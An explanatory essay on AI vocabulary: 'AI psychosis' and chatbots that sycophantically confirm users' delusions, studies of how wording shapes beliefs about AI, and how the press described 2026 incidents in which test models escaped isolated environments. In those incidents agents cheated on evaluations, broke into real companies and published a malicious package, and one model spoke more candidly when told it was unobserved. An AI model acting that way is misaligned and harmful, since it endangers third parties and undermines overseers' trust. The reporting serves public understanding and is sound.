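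A little arithmetic shows why agreement can be so powerful. Suppose someone treats every agreeing reply as evidence, and thinks agreement is $k$ times as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. After $n$ such replies,

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times k^{\,n}$$

Someone who begins 10% sure has odds of 1 to 9. With $k = 1.5$, ten agreeing replies raise the odds to about 6.4 to 1, which is 86% sure. But if the chatbot would have agreed either way, its agreement is worth nothing, $k$ should be 1, and the person should still be 10% sure. A friend who objected as often as he agreed, and whose objections counted equally, would also have left the belief at 10%. (The numbers are invented. Dolan reports that Østergaard makes a similar comparison, with theories of psychosis in which people give too much weight to confirming evidence.)

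Olisaeloka and colleagues think it equally plausible that a person who is already becoming ill turns to the chatbot because of the illness, and that heavy use then makes the illness worse. They call the pathway "probabilistic rather than deterministic", since most people who use chatbots heavily don't become deluded.

So far the evidence for the loop is mostly indirect. Dohnány et al. ran simulations in which a user and a chatbot amplify each other's beliefs, which shows that the loop would work if people and chatbots behave as the model assumes. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (2026) found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual. In the seventh, researchers tested chatbots on simulated users with increasingly delusional ideas. This work supports one half of the loop, that chatbots can encourage delusions. To show the other half, researchers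 would need to follow real people over time, preferably with their chat logs.

### A patient with chat logs

*You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) draws on the chat logs of one patient. She was 26, worked in medicine, and had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant. She had never been psychotic. Her brother, a software engineer, had died three years earlier. After 36 hours without sleep she began using GPT-4o, and during another sleepless night she asked it whether he had left behind an AI version of himself for her to find.

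At first the chatbot warned her that it could never replace her brother and that a "full consciousness download" was impossible. When she pressed it to use "magical realism energy", it produced a long list of his traces online and told her that "digital resurrection tools" were emerging. As she became convinced, it told her that she wasn't crazy and was "at the edge of something". Hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital, agitated and sure that ChatGPT was testing her. Her delusions cleared with antipsychotic medication, and she went home after seven days.

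Three months later she became ill again. She had stopped the antipsychotic, restarted the stimulant, resumed her long conversations and lost sleep on a flight. By then she was using GPT-5, which she found "much harder to manipulate". She again believed she was in contact with her brother, and also that ChatGPT was taking over her phone.

Pierre and colleagues argue both sides of whether the chatbot caused the patient's psychosis. In the logs, the chatbot helped to form the first delusion, unlike a television that a patient merely has delusions about. But the second episode came largely without its encouragement, and lack of sleep, the stimulant and her self-described tendency towards magical thinking could each have played a part. The second episode suggests that she was vulnerable whatever the chatbot said, but it doesn't rule out the chatbot as a cause of the first.

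This patient had worked with LLMs and knew how they function, so her case also complicates the idea that better education would protect people. Olisaeloka and colleagues expect users who understand AI less to be more vulnerable.

Drugs complicate other cases. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a 2026 report, describes a man in his thirties who had taken several drugs, including psilocybin and ketamine, before he became manic. A chatbot then told him he was having a spiritual awakening. He had delusions and slept badly but didn't hallucinate.

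### Counting cases in hospital records

As late as February 2026, Kumari and Otermans wrote that no epidemiological studies existed. Two searches of medical records now give some idea of how often doctors notice the problem.

The first comes from Denmark. Aarhus University's *New research* reports that Østergaard's group searched the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT", and for misspellings that ChatGPT supplied. Of the 126 patients whose notes contained one of these words, 38 seemed to have suffered harm. Delusions were the main problem in only 11 of those 38. Others had suicidal thoughts, eating disorders or compulsions. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

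The largest study so far, *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, appeared in October 2026. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. They kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder and read the notes that mentioned AI. In 28 patients, chatbot use had made the psychosis worse. In another 28, AI was part of a delusion but the notes recorded no chatbot use. The remaining 17 had used AI for ordinary things such as finding recipes.

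So the number of patients who had delusions about AI but no recorded chatbot use equalled the number whom a chatbot seemed to have harmed. This fits an older pattern. *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, a 2025 commentary, observes that patients have believed in turn that the radio, the television and the internet were sending them messages. It accepts that chatbots differ from these technologies because they reply to the patient.

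Bergson and colleagues also applied the four roles to the 28 cases. They classed the chatbot as an amplifier in 18, the object in six, a catalyst in three and a co-author in none. One case fitted none of the roles. The lack of co-authors may be due more to the medical notes than to the chatbots, because a doctor who writes "believes ChatGPT confirms his theory" hasn't recorded how the theory developed over a thousand messages.

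Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 patients who had used AI for ordinary things. Bergson and colleagues suggest that people may be especially vulnerable early in an illness. That is plausible, though doctors may also ask more about recent habits when they see someone for the first time. A first psychotic episode also isn't the same as a first illness. Of the 28 patients, 24 had a record of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of those having a first episode did too.

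Seven of the 28 had schizophrenia, seven had bipolar disorder with psychotic features, and eight had unspecified psychosis. None had a primary diagnosis of delusional disorder, which counts against MacCabe's naming proposal, at least for people ill enough to reach a hospital. The diagnoses are only weak evidence against the wider claim that chatbot cases are mostly delusions without other symptoms, because the researchers had excluded everyone without a psychotic diagnosis.

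Of the 28 interactions, 24 came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Bergson and colleagues connect this with the model's sycophancy but add that their design can't show causation. Chatbots also became much more popular over the same period, and doctors had more reason to ask about chatbot use after the 2025 news stories.

### How common is it?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is roughly 560,000 people a week.

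That is a lot of people, but the figure doesn't show that ChatGPT made any of them ill. "Possible signs" in a conversation are not a diagnosis. Schizophrenia alone affects roughly one person in 300 worldwide, which would be more than 2.5 million of 800 million users if they resembled the general population. Many people with psychosis would therefore appear in the conversations even if chatbots were harmless. The weekly figure also doesn't show how many different people are affected in a year.

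OpenAI also estimated that 0.01% of messages contained such signs. Tong and colleagues put ChatGPT's traffic at 18 billion messages a week in July 2025. At that volume, about 1.8 million messages a week would be flagged, an average of three per flagged user. That doesn't look much like the very long conversations in the news, though a small number of users could easily have hundreds of flagged messages each.

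Bergson and colleagues note that their rate, 28 in 215,712 or 0.013%, "converges with" OpenAI's numbers. Their figure is the share of psychiatric patients whose notes mentioned the problem over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users and of messages in a single week. There would be no reason to expect these figures to match even if they were all accurate, so their similarity seems to offer little reassurance.

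Specialists disagree about what the low hospital counts mean. Torous, who treats psychosis, expected a wave of patients when he read about AI psychosis, but it "never came". He is comfortable saying that chatbots very rarely act as catalysts. Østergaard thinks the Danish records show only "the tip of the iceberg", since they include only cases that staff happened to write down.

The Danish student's story supports Østergaard on this point. The student mentioned ChatGPT when he arrived at the hospital, but nobody followed up. He kept using it on the ward, where it continued to confirm his delusions. About six months after he left, he read in a newspaper article about chatbot delusions that the reporters had failed to find a Danish case, and he contacted them. Until then, a search for catalysts would probably have missed him.

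Support groups see a different set of people. The Human Line Project, founded in 2025 for people affected by AI delusions, has reported that more than 60% of its members had no history of mental illness. At Vanderbilt, the chatbot looked like a catalyst in only three of 28 cases. Both figures could be right, because people with an existing illness are more likely to have a psychiatrist, and people who blame a chatbot are more likely to join such a group. Some members may also have had earlier symptoms that no doctor recorded.

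Age is another complication, because many schizophrenia-like disorders begin in adolescence and early adulthood, which is also when people use generative AI most, according to *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review. Some young people will therefore, by coincidence, become psychotic while using a chatbot heavily.

Chatbots probably make some people's delusions worse, and quite possibly start them occasionally. The chat logs are the best evidence for this. Østergaard is "quite certain" that there is a causal relationship, but told Aarhus University that his personal opinion is "quite uninteresting" until someone tests the hypothesis. No study yet supports a confident estimate of how often this happens, and any estimate would depend on which people were counted.

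### The developers' meaning

By January 2026 the phrase had gained a second meaning, a compulsive absorption in working with AI agents. That month Armin Ronacher, the programmer who created the web framework Flask, published a blog post called "Agent Psychosis", about how compulsive building software with agents can be. In a March interview Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, used "AI psychosis" to describe his own absorption in what agents now let him do. Axios was covering the slang by April.

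In the slang sense, a person can have AI psychosis without losing contact with reality. An agent can do in an afternoon what used to take a programmer weeks, so a programmer who stays up until four in the morning to start one more task may be right about what the agent can do. But they spend too much time on it and get too excited, or sometimes think too highly of what they have built. The developers were also using a different product from most people in the clinical cases. They gave agents work to do, while people in the clinical cases mostly talked to a chatbot about themselves or the universe.

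The two meanings overlap slightly. Little sleep, long solitary sessions and a sense of having found something extraordinary also appear in many of the clinical reports. Pierre and colleagues list as red flags immersion at the expense of human company and "deification", which means treating the chatbot as a superhuman intelligence. A programmer could joke about having AI psychosis and become seriously unwell within months, and his friends might think he was still joking.

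### Concept creep, or a joke?

In 2016 the Australian psychologist Nick Haslam introduced the term "concept creep" for the way psychology's concepts of harm, such as trauma, bullying and addiction, gradually broaden. He described a concept as creeping horizontally when it extends to a new kind of thing, as when "bullying" spread from playgrounds to offices and the internet, and vertically when it extends to milder cases, as when people call an upsetting exam a trauma.

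The clinical phrase has probably crept vertically, to cover milder cases. Journalists who use "AI psychosis" in earnest for someone who is infatuated with a chatbot, or who spent two weeks on a worthless theory and then dropped it, are stretching a word for severe illness. Torous objects to this habit. Haslam didn't think that creep was always bad, because a wider concept can draw attention to harms that people used to ignore. A family might take a relative's fixation more seriously if it has an alarming name. But someone who read only about the mild cases could underestimate what psychosis does to people.

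The slang looks different. A programmer who says he has AI psychosis is normally exaggerating, like someone who says he is addicted to a television series. Neither he nor his listeners usually think he has the same condition as a hospital patient. The exaggeration is funny only if the term's original meaning stays severe.

People who dislike the joke can reply that psychosis is a frightening condition, and that someone who has started to have strange beliefs may be less willing to mention them if colleagues use the word for a productive weekend. The Center for Humanities Computing's *New article in Schizophrenia Bulletin* reports that Østergaard and his co-author, Kristoffer Nielbo, have a related complaint about computing's use of "hallucination", a metaphor they consider imprecise and potentially stigmatising. Their objection seems at least as strong against "psychosis", which refers to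 a whole condition and not a single symptom.

The joke is probably harmless among programmers who all know what it means, though not necessarily to a colleague who has been ill. It causes more trouble when other people hear it. The headline "AI executive admits to AI psychosis" would repeat his words accurately but misrepresent his health. It would be worse if someone who learned the phrase from developers read that a neighbour's son has AI psychosis and concluded that he was working too hard. Ronacher's variant, "agent psychosis", at least makes clear that the subject is agents, but "agent obsession" would mean the same thing without using the name of an illness.

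### The CNET entry beside both meanings

The warning in CNET's glossary that AI psychosis isn't a clinical diagnosis is correct and useful. The rest of the entry says that people become overly fixated on chatbots and then lose touch with reality. That describes cases where the chatbot is a catalyst much better than cases where it is an amplifier. In most of the Vanderbilt cases it was an amplifier, worsening symptoms that already existed or were just emerging.

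This difference could mislead readers about who is at risk. Someone with bipolar disorder who uses a chatbot for an hour a day may read the entry, decide that he isn't fixated, and feel safe. But Østergaard told Aarhus University that enough is known to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder, and he urged caution.

The entry doesn't mention the slang meaning. A reader who looks up the phrase after hearing Karpathy use it would find that "overly fixated" fits him quite well and might suppose the rest of the entry does too. A slightly longer entry could fill both gaps: "Delusions that begin or get worse during heavy chatbot use, often in people who already have a mental illness or its first signs. This is not a medical diagnosis. Programmers also use the phrase jokingly for an obsession with AI agents."

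## Experiments and surveys on whether wording changes beliefs about AI

Many people who write about AI assume that their wording affects what readers believe about it. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) states that the language people use for AI systems strongly affects what they think of those systems. It cites the objection to "hallucination" and Ibrahim and Cheng's count of human terms in research papers, but neither shows what readers came to believe. Studies that measured readers' beliefs mostly found smaller and less consistent effects than the review implies.

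### One system under several names

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2021) gave the same system different names. In their first study, 397 people, most of them in the UK, each rated one of ten terms on five-point scales. "Artificial intelligence" scored 2.39 for human qualities such as having intentions, compared with 1.65 for "computer", and people thought it harder to control. But the name made no significant difference to how well participants thought the system would do 13 tasks compared with a human, from predicting the weather to diagnosing mental illness.

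The second study had 622 participants, who read about a worker called Chris. In one version, a system assigns Chris a machine part to check, and in the other, it evaluates his performance from recordings of his calls with customers. Within each version, Langer and colleagues changed only what the system was called, and they included a human manager for comparison. Participants rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

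| Who or what decides | Trust when evaluating Chris | Trust when assigning his work |
|---|---|---|
| A manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Robot | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Automated system | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |

People trusted a system to evaluate Chris 1.19 points more when it was called a "sophisticated statistical model" than when it was called "artificial intelligence". The difference is about one standard deviation, a large effect in psychology. But people trusted the "sophisticated statistical model" least when the task was assigning his work. The task mattered more than the name, since trust in "artificial intelligence" was almost 2.5 points higher when it only assigned work than when it evaluated him.

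The names also affected ratings of fairness, but not a longer seven-question measure of whether the procedure was just. Each figure in the table comes from only 40 to 48 people, so the exact order might well change if the study were repeated. Only one of the names included the complimentary word "sophisticated".

The study was partly a warning to other researchers. In 2018 Min Kyung Lee found no significant difference between people's trust in an algorithm and in a manager to assign work. Langer and colleagues got the same result when they called the system a "computer program" or a "robot", but with the other four names people trusted it significantly less than the manager. One of those four was "algorithm", the word Lee used, so differences in wording can't be the only reason the results disagree.

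### Human-like and plain descriptions

Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, tested whether people trust a product more when its description uses human terms. They invented eight pairs of products, such as two drones or two shopping assistants, and wrote two short descriptions of each product. The human-like descriptions credited the product with thinking, talking, acting on its own or having neurons. For each pair, the 954 participants chose between one product described in human terms and one described plainly.

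Participants chose the product with the human-like description in 2,544 of 4,985 choices (51%) when asked which they would trust for their own use, and also 51% of the time when asked which would give its users better output. Chance alone could easily move a result based on that many choices by about 1.4 percentage points either way (treating each choice as independent), so a large average effect is unlikely.

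The exceptions were personal assistants and recommender systems, where people tended to prefer the human-like descriptions, and drones, where they preferred the plain descriptions in the first of two rounds. But Inie and colleagues ran 32 such tests (eight pairs, two questions and two rounds), and five were significant, when chance alone would produce one or two. Some participants also explained that they had picked the lesser of two evils, which a forced choice records as trust.

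*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested longer and more realistic texts. The researchers edited published articles about LLMs or recommendation systems into two versions, each seven or eight pages long. The human-like version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version stated that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, 718 people in the United States answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans could lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, whether safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society.

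Hou and colleagues analysed the answers with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results:

$$BF_{10} = \frac{P(\text{results} \mid \text{the wording has an effect})}{P(\text{results} \mid \text{the wording has no effect})}$$

A value of 10 means that the results are ten times as likely if there is an effect as if there is none, and a value of 0.1 means that they are ten times as likely if there is none. This method can therefore provide evidence that an effect is absent or very small, whereas an ordinary significance test can only fail to find one. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, how AI will compare with human teachers. For the articles about LLMs alone, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on the one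 about teachers.

Hou and colleagues gave another 97 people articles warning of catastrophe, to check whether anything read in a single sitting could change people's minds. These readers became less positive about AI's impact on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). The second result is less secure because the questions about testing weren't the same before and after. Even these articles produced no clear change in whether people thought humans might lose control of AI.

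Hou and colleagues point out that an effect too small to detect in one session could still build up over years of headlines, or matter because so many people read them. This is reasonable, but a much longer study would be needed to support it. So far, the evidence suggests that replacing "thinks" with "processes" in one article does little to change its readers' opinions.

### Messages that make a claim

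Other experiments changed what people heard about AI as well as the wording, and found clearer effects. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) assigned 470 people to watch either no video or one of three videos about LLMs, each under five minutes long. One video presented LLMs as machines, one as tools, and one as companions with intentions of their own. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how far LLMs have each of 40 mental capacities, such as remembering things or feeling tired.

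Those who saw the companion video gave an average rating of 2.76, compared with 2.40 for everyone else. For emotional capacities, the ratings were 2.15 and 1.62, so even those who saw the video mostly thought that LLMs have little emotional life. The difference remained when Chen and colleagues left out the five capacities that the video had mentioned, and it appeared again nine months later with 604 new participants.

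This doesn't contradict Hou and colleagues, because the companion video made a claim about what LLMs are. Someone who believes a video's claim that LLMs have intentions has learned something, or been misled, whatever words the narrator used.

People who saw the companion video trusted LLM output less than those who saw the tool video (4.31 compared with 4.77), although people often worry that human-like descriptions lead to too much trust. In the follow-up, the machine video made people less likely to accept answers that contradicted themselves, such as one stating that you can dive at a sunken city and then that diving there is completely banned. If the aim is to make people check answers, explaining how an LLM works may help more than calling it a tool.

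Warning labels are closer to glossary entries. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a dilemma from their own lives with a sycophantic chatbot. Some saw no label, some saw a basic notice that it was AI, and others saw a more explicit warning about the chatbot's sycophancy or its effects.

The basic notice made no significant difference to how people saw the chatbot. The explicit warnings lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the warning and the kind of trust. An effect of 0.18 is small, and means that about 57% of people who saw the warning would trust the chatbot less than the average person who didn't. The warnings had only a limited effect on how much its advice swayed people. So someone may learn what sycophancy is and trust the chatbot slightly less, but still follow its advice.

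### The public's own metaphors

People already have their own ideas about AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ..." and analysed about 11,800 answers collected between May 2023 and August 2024. They sorted most of the answers into 20 groups. The largest were tools and brains, at 10% each, and search engines, at 9%, while only 57 people compared AI to a thief.

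They scored each metaphor for human-likeness with a version of AnthroScore, the measure based on whether "he", "she" or "it" best fits a sentence. They also scored warmth and competence by comparing the metaphor with lists of words people associate with each quality. The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period, as more people chose teachers, friends and assistants and fewer chose computers and search engines. Warmth also rose, and competence fell by 8%.

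To see how the metaphors related to trust, Cheng and colleagues first predicted each person's trust in AI from age, gender, ethnicity, survey date and use of AI tools. These explained 12% of the variation in trust. Adding the 20 groups of metaphors explained another 3%, and adding the scores for warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6%. Warmth and competence predicted trust much better than human-likeness did, and people who compared AI to a thief tended to have low trust in it.

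Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. Someone who calls AI a friend may trust it because of the metaphor, or may have chosen the metaphor because they already trusted it. The researchers still recommend metaphors that lead to more appropriate levels of trust, and suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god". It may well be, but the videos give no reason to expect that calling AI a tool would make people more cautious.

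In a small experiment reported in *How Far Do Capability Cues Travel?*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) showed 270 Reddit users an AI assistant with either one function or three. Displaying three functions reliably changed only how versatile people thought the assistant was. People who thought it more versatile also tended to think it more intelligent, and those who thought it more intelligent found it more human-like and more trustworthy. These correlations could misleadingly suggest that displaying more functions would raise trust.

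### Hearing a word and understanding it

Cheng and colleagues cite a figure that over 90% of Americans have heard of AI. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of surveys, finds that awareness and familiarity are rising but remain uneven. People find it much harder to apply the word than to recognise it. In December 2022, Pew Research Center asked US adults to identify the use of AI in six everyday examples, and only 30% got all six right.

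Attitude surveys rarely show whether people understand more specialised terms, because pollsters avoid using them. Eileen Yam, who oversees Pew's research on AI, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that she wouldn't put "algorithmic bias" in a question for the general public. Even with simpler wording, up to about a fifth of people answer "not sure" to some questions about AI.

When Langer and colleagues asked how familiar some terms were, "computer" scored 4.34 on a five-point scale, "algorithm" 3.26, "artificial intelligence" 2.98 and "machine learning" 2.79. The ratings predate ChatGPT, so the score for "artificial intelligence" would presumably be higher now. But the researchers asked whether a term felt familiar and was part of everyday life, so someone could rate it highly and still be wrong about what it means.

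People can also feel that they understand AI better without changing their beliefs about it. In the first study by Chen and colleagues, people who had watched a video were more confident in their ratings of LLMs' mental capacities than people who hadn't (4.95 compared with 4.47 out of seven). But their ratings, averaged over the three videos, were not significantly different from the other group's. A glossary might also make readers more confident in what they already believe.

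A better survey would therefore ask people whether they have heard a term, ask them to explain it, and then give them cases to sort. Someone may truthfully say they have heard of "AI agents" but imagine software for estate agents. Someone else may have heard "AI psychosis" only as a programmers' joke. A survey that asked only whether they had heard a term would count both as familiar with it.

### Five surveys with different questions

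*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five US surveys from 2026 that asked about AI in different ways. All five found more negative views than positive ones. Each had between 1,320 and 3,488 participants, and Roser excluded surveys that anyone can sign up for because these can be badly biased. If small changes in wording had large effects on general attitudes, the surveys should have disagreed about whether people like AI.

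The table gives Roser's figures where he reports them. The negative figure for Gallup comes from Semafor. The Annenberg figures come from an earlier survey in the same year, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*.

| Survey | What it asked about | Negative | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew | Concern or excitement about AI in daily life | 52% | 9% |
| Gallup and Bentley University | More harm or more good | Nearly 40% | 9% |
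| Quinnipiac | More harm or more good | 55% | 34% |
| Annenberg | Effect on the US over the next decade | 42% | 17% |
| Ipsos | Good or bad for society | 17% "extremely bad" | 2% "extremely good" |

The size of the positive group varies widely between surveys, and Roser points to the answer options as one reason. Pew lets people say that they are equally concerned and excited, and 37% did. Among those who took a side, 85% were negative in Pew's survey and 62% in Quinnipiac's. The two questions differ in other ways too, but the gap suggests that many people who choose a middle answer would be positive if they had to pick a side.

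Pew has also changed its wording. In 2021 it introduced the question with a short definition and asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs". The 2026 version, printed in full in Pew Research Center (2026), refers to "artificial intelligence (AI)" and has the same answer options. Pew found that 37% of people were more concerned than excited in 2021, 38% in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and the share has stayed close to that since. The arrival of ChatGPT in late 2022 seems a much more likely cause of the jump than the change in wording.

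Roser's comparison is good evidence that the negative majority isn't caused by one survey's phrasing. It is weaker evidence about whether vocabulary affects opinion, because all five surveys called AI by its usual name, and none asked half its participants about "automated statistics" instead. Participants in all five had also lived through the same years of headlines, so if words like "rogue" had made Americans more negative, the effect would be present in every survey.

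Wording matters more when someone reports an answer as a belief. In September 2026 Quinnipiac asked how concerned people were that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and 73% were somewhat or very concerned. Roser writes that most Americans believe there is such a risk. They probably do, but a person who is "somewhat concerned" might think the chance is one in ten or one in a million, and the question didn't measure likelihood.

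### Why a name can matter for one product and not for AI in general

The people who read about Chris knew almost nothing about the system except its name and job. Langer and colleagues explain that people with so little information have to rely on whatever stands out. Opinions about AI in general draw on much more, such as years of news and people's own use of chatbots.

Suppose that an opinion is simply the average of someone's impressions so far, on a scale from 1 to 7. If $n$ earlier impressions average $a$, and a new description counts as $m$ impressions with a value of $b$, then

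$$\text{new opinion} = \frac{n a + m b}{n + m}$$

If a description counts as five impressions, each with a value of 5, someone with 200 earlier impressions of AI that average 3 moves to an average of about 3.05, a change too small for any survey to detect. Someone with two earlier impressions of a new product, also averaging 3, moves to about 4.4. These numbers are invented, and real people surely give more weight to some impressions than to others. By this reasoning, names should matter most when a product is new, and less once people have used it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) cites an analysis of many earlier studies which found that trust depends more on features of the system, such as reliability, than on the person using it or the surroundings.

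Effects on particular products can also cancel out. The term "statistical model" raised trust when the system evaluated Chris and lowered it when the system assigned his work. Someone asked about AI in general has to combine many such cases, so they could become warier of automated job evaluations and still give Pew the same answer as last year. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) advises against treating AI as a single category because participants' ratings of minds and moral standing varied so much across 14 kinds of AI.

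The catastrophe articles show that general attitudes can change when the new information is dramatic enough. The information in a text seems to affect them more than whether the text describes AI in human terms.

### An experiment on glossary definitions

None of the experiments above varied the words "agent", "alignment", "misaligned" or "AI psychosis". A fairly simple experiment could test the definitions people find when they look these words up. For "alignment", researchers could recruit 1,600 adults who don't work in technology, ask them whether they have heard the word and what they think it means, then randomly assign them to four groups.

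- **Group A** reads the CNET entry, which describes alignment as tweaking an AI to produce the desired outcome.
- **Group B** reads an entry of the same length which explains that an aligned AI pursues the goals people intend even when nobody is checking, and that no known method guarantees this.
- **Group C** reads the text given to group B, but with an invented word such as "pelding" in place of "alignment".
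- **Group D** reads a definition of an unrelated term, such as "token".

All participants would then judge some cases. In one, a company announces that it has finished aligning its new model, which has passed all its safety tests. Participants would say whether the model could still behave differently once customers are using it. In another, a chatbot gives bad financial advice because users rate flattery highly. Participants would say whether making the chatbot more capable would solve the problem. Alignment researchers would agree on the correct answers in advance. Participants would also estimate how risky each system is and answer Pew's question about concern and excitement.

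The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest difference worth finding. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $d$ between two groups, when a share $p$ of people get a case right, a common rule of thumb is

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^{2}}$$

If about half of people get a case right and a difference of ten percentage points would matter, each group needs $16 \times 0.25 / 0.01 = 400$ people.

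If group A did better than group D, the CNET entry would be useful despite its faults. If the two groups did equally well, the entry would be harmless but wouldn't teach anyone much about these cases. If group A did worse, the entry would be misleading people about risk. Comparing groups B and C would show whether the everyday associations of "alignment", such as straightening the wheels of a car, interfere with a good definition. Groups A and B differ in both facts and wording, so comparing them would help an editor choose an entry but wouldn't show which of the two caused any difference in results.

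Group B would have an unfair advantage on any case that its definition nearly answers, so the cases should require participants to apply the idea to something new. The researchers should also test everyone again a week later without showing them the definitions, because most people who look up a word don't keep the glossary open afterwards.

The same design would work for the other words with different cases. For "AI psychosis", participants could read about a man with bipolar disorder who uses a chatbot for an hour a day and a programmer who announces online that he has AI psychosis, then decide whose family should be more worried. For "anthropomorphism", they could say whether a company can reduce it. For "agent", the cases should involve actions as well as answers. *Assistant or Actor?* points out that when an agent sends an email or changes a file, users have to judge whether it should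 have acted at all, which is a separate question from whether its output is correct.

Based on the experiments so far, the definitions would probably change how people judge the cases but not how they answer Pew's question. A bad definition could still do harm, because someone can misjudge a particular risk without changing their overall opinion of AI.

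## The language of the 2026 AI agent incidents

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems, and companies and journalists had to use these terms to describe what happened. Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies' own reports, which reporters then reworded.

### Four headlines for one break-in

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that models it was testing for hacking ability had got out of an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Fortune's *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026) says the models did this "in order to cheat on an evaluation". Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company’s Systems by Mistake* (2026) gives nearly the opposite impression, saying that the models acted "inadvertently".

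Both versions are partly right, because they concern different parties' intentions. OpenAI didn't mean its models to attack anyone, so the break-in was a mistake on its part. But the models took many steps to get out of one system and into another, which doesn't happen inadvertently. "Cheat" seems fair, since it only means getting a score by forbidden means. "Secretly" requires evidence that the models hid what they were doing, not just that nobody was watching.

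Fatimah (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*, attributed the word "rogue" to OpenAI. The statement she quotes from Sam Altman, its chief executive, is much blander: "We had a significant security incident during evaluation of our models." OpenAI is the subject of that sentence, but "had" does not imply that anyone did anything. The wording in Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) is better than either, because "its" makes clear whose model it was and "caused" makes no claim about motive.

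### From "operational failure" to "misaligned"

Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. All three happened in tests built by Irregular, a security firm. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) judged them "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software around a model.) Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. By Anthropic's account, Claude attacked real companies mostly because it believed they were part of the exercise.

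That judgement is close to Christiano's definition of alignment, under which an assistant who misunderstands the situation can still be aligned. But in September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that added a fourth incident and revised the July judgement. Anthropic now called the behaviour misaligned and named two faults, "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". It also conceded that it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said it believed.

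Anthropic changed its mind because of experiments. In the incident that worried it most, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the evidence from that run one piece at a time, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its steps. When the researchers made the signs that the target was real more obvious, the model acknowledged that possibility more often but went ahead about as often. It abandoned the original attack only after receiving an explicit message that the system was live.

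"Reckless" describes these results fairly well: a reckless driver doesn't want to hit anyone, but knows there is a risk and drives on. Researchers can also measure this tendency. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. The word fits Anthropic's internal research model less well. That model spent a long time checking whether the internet it had reached was real and stopped when it worked out that it was, although in most reruns it carried on.

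Anthropic also reported that Claude never tried to hide evidence of its actions. This rules out the most alarming interpretation, but doesn't show that the model was candid. When researchers interrupted the Mythos 5 run to ask whether its actions might do real harm, it acknowledged that they might 13% of the time, or 27% when told its answer was a private note that the operators wouldn't read. Anthropic considers the effect small.

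TechSpot wrote that the models "went rogue" and dismissed the phrase "failure of operational security" as "corpo-speak". But operational security did fail, and Anthropic still believes that properly isolated tests would have prevented the incidents. The July account wrongly treated operational failure and misalignment as competing explanations when both were true.

### "Breakout"

In September the Wall Street Journal reported that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during another test by Irregular. The newspaper called this the "first known breakout by Google's AI" in its headline, as did The Straits Times in *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (2026). The word "breakout" suggests a prisoner that wanted to escape and guards who failed to stop it.

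Moon (2026), *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, uses "escaped" in its headline, but the summary underneath refers to a misconfiguration by Google's testing partner. The published facts don't support "escaped". Google said that Gemini thought the three websites were within the scope of its test, and that it stopped when it realised they belonged to real companies. Irregular attributed the incident to the same problem that had affected other AI companies.

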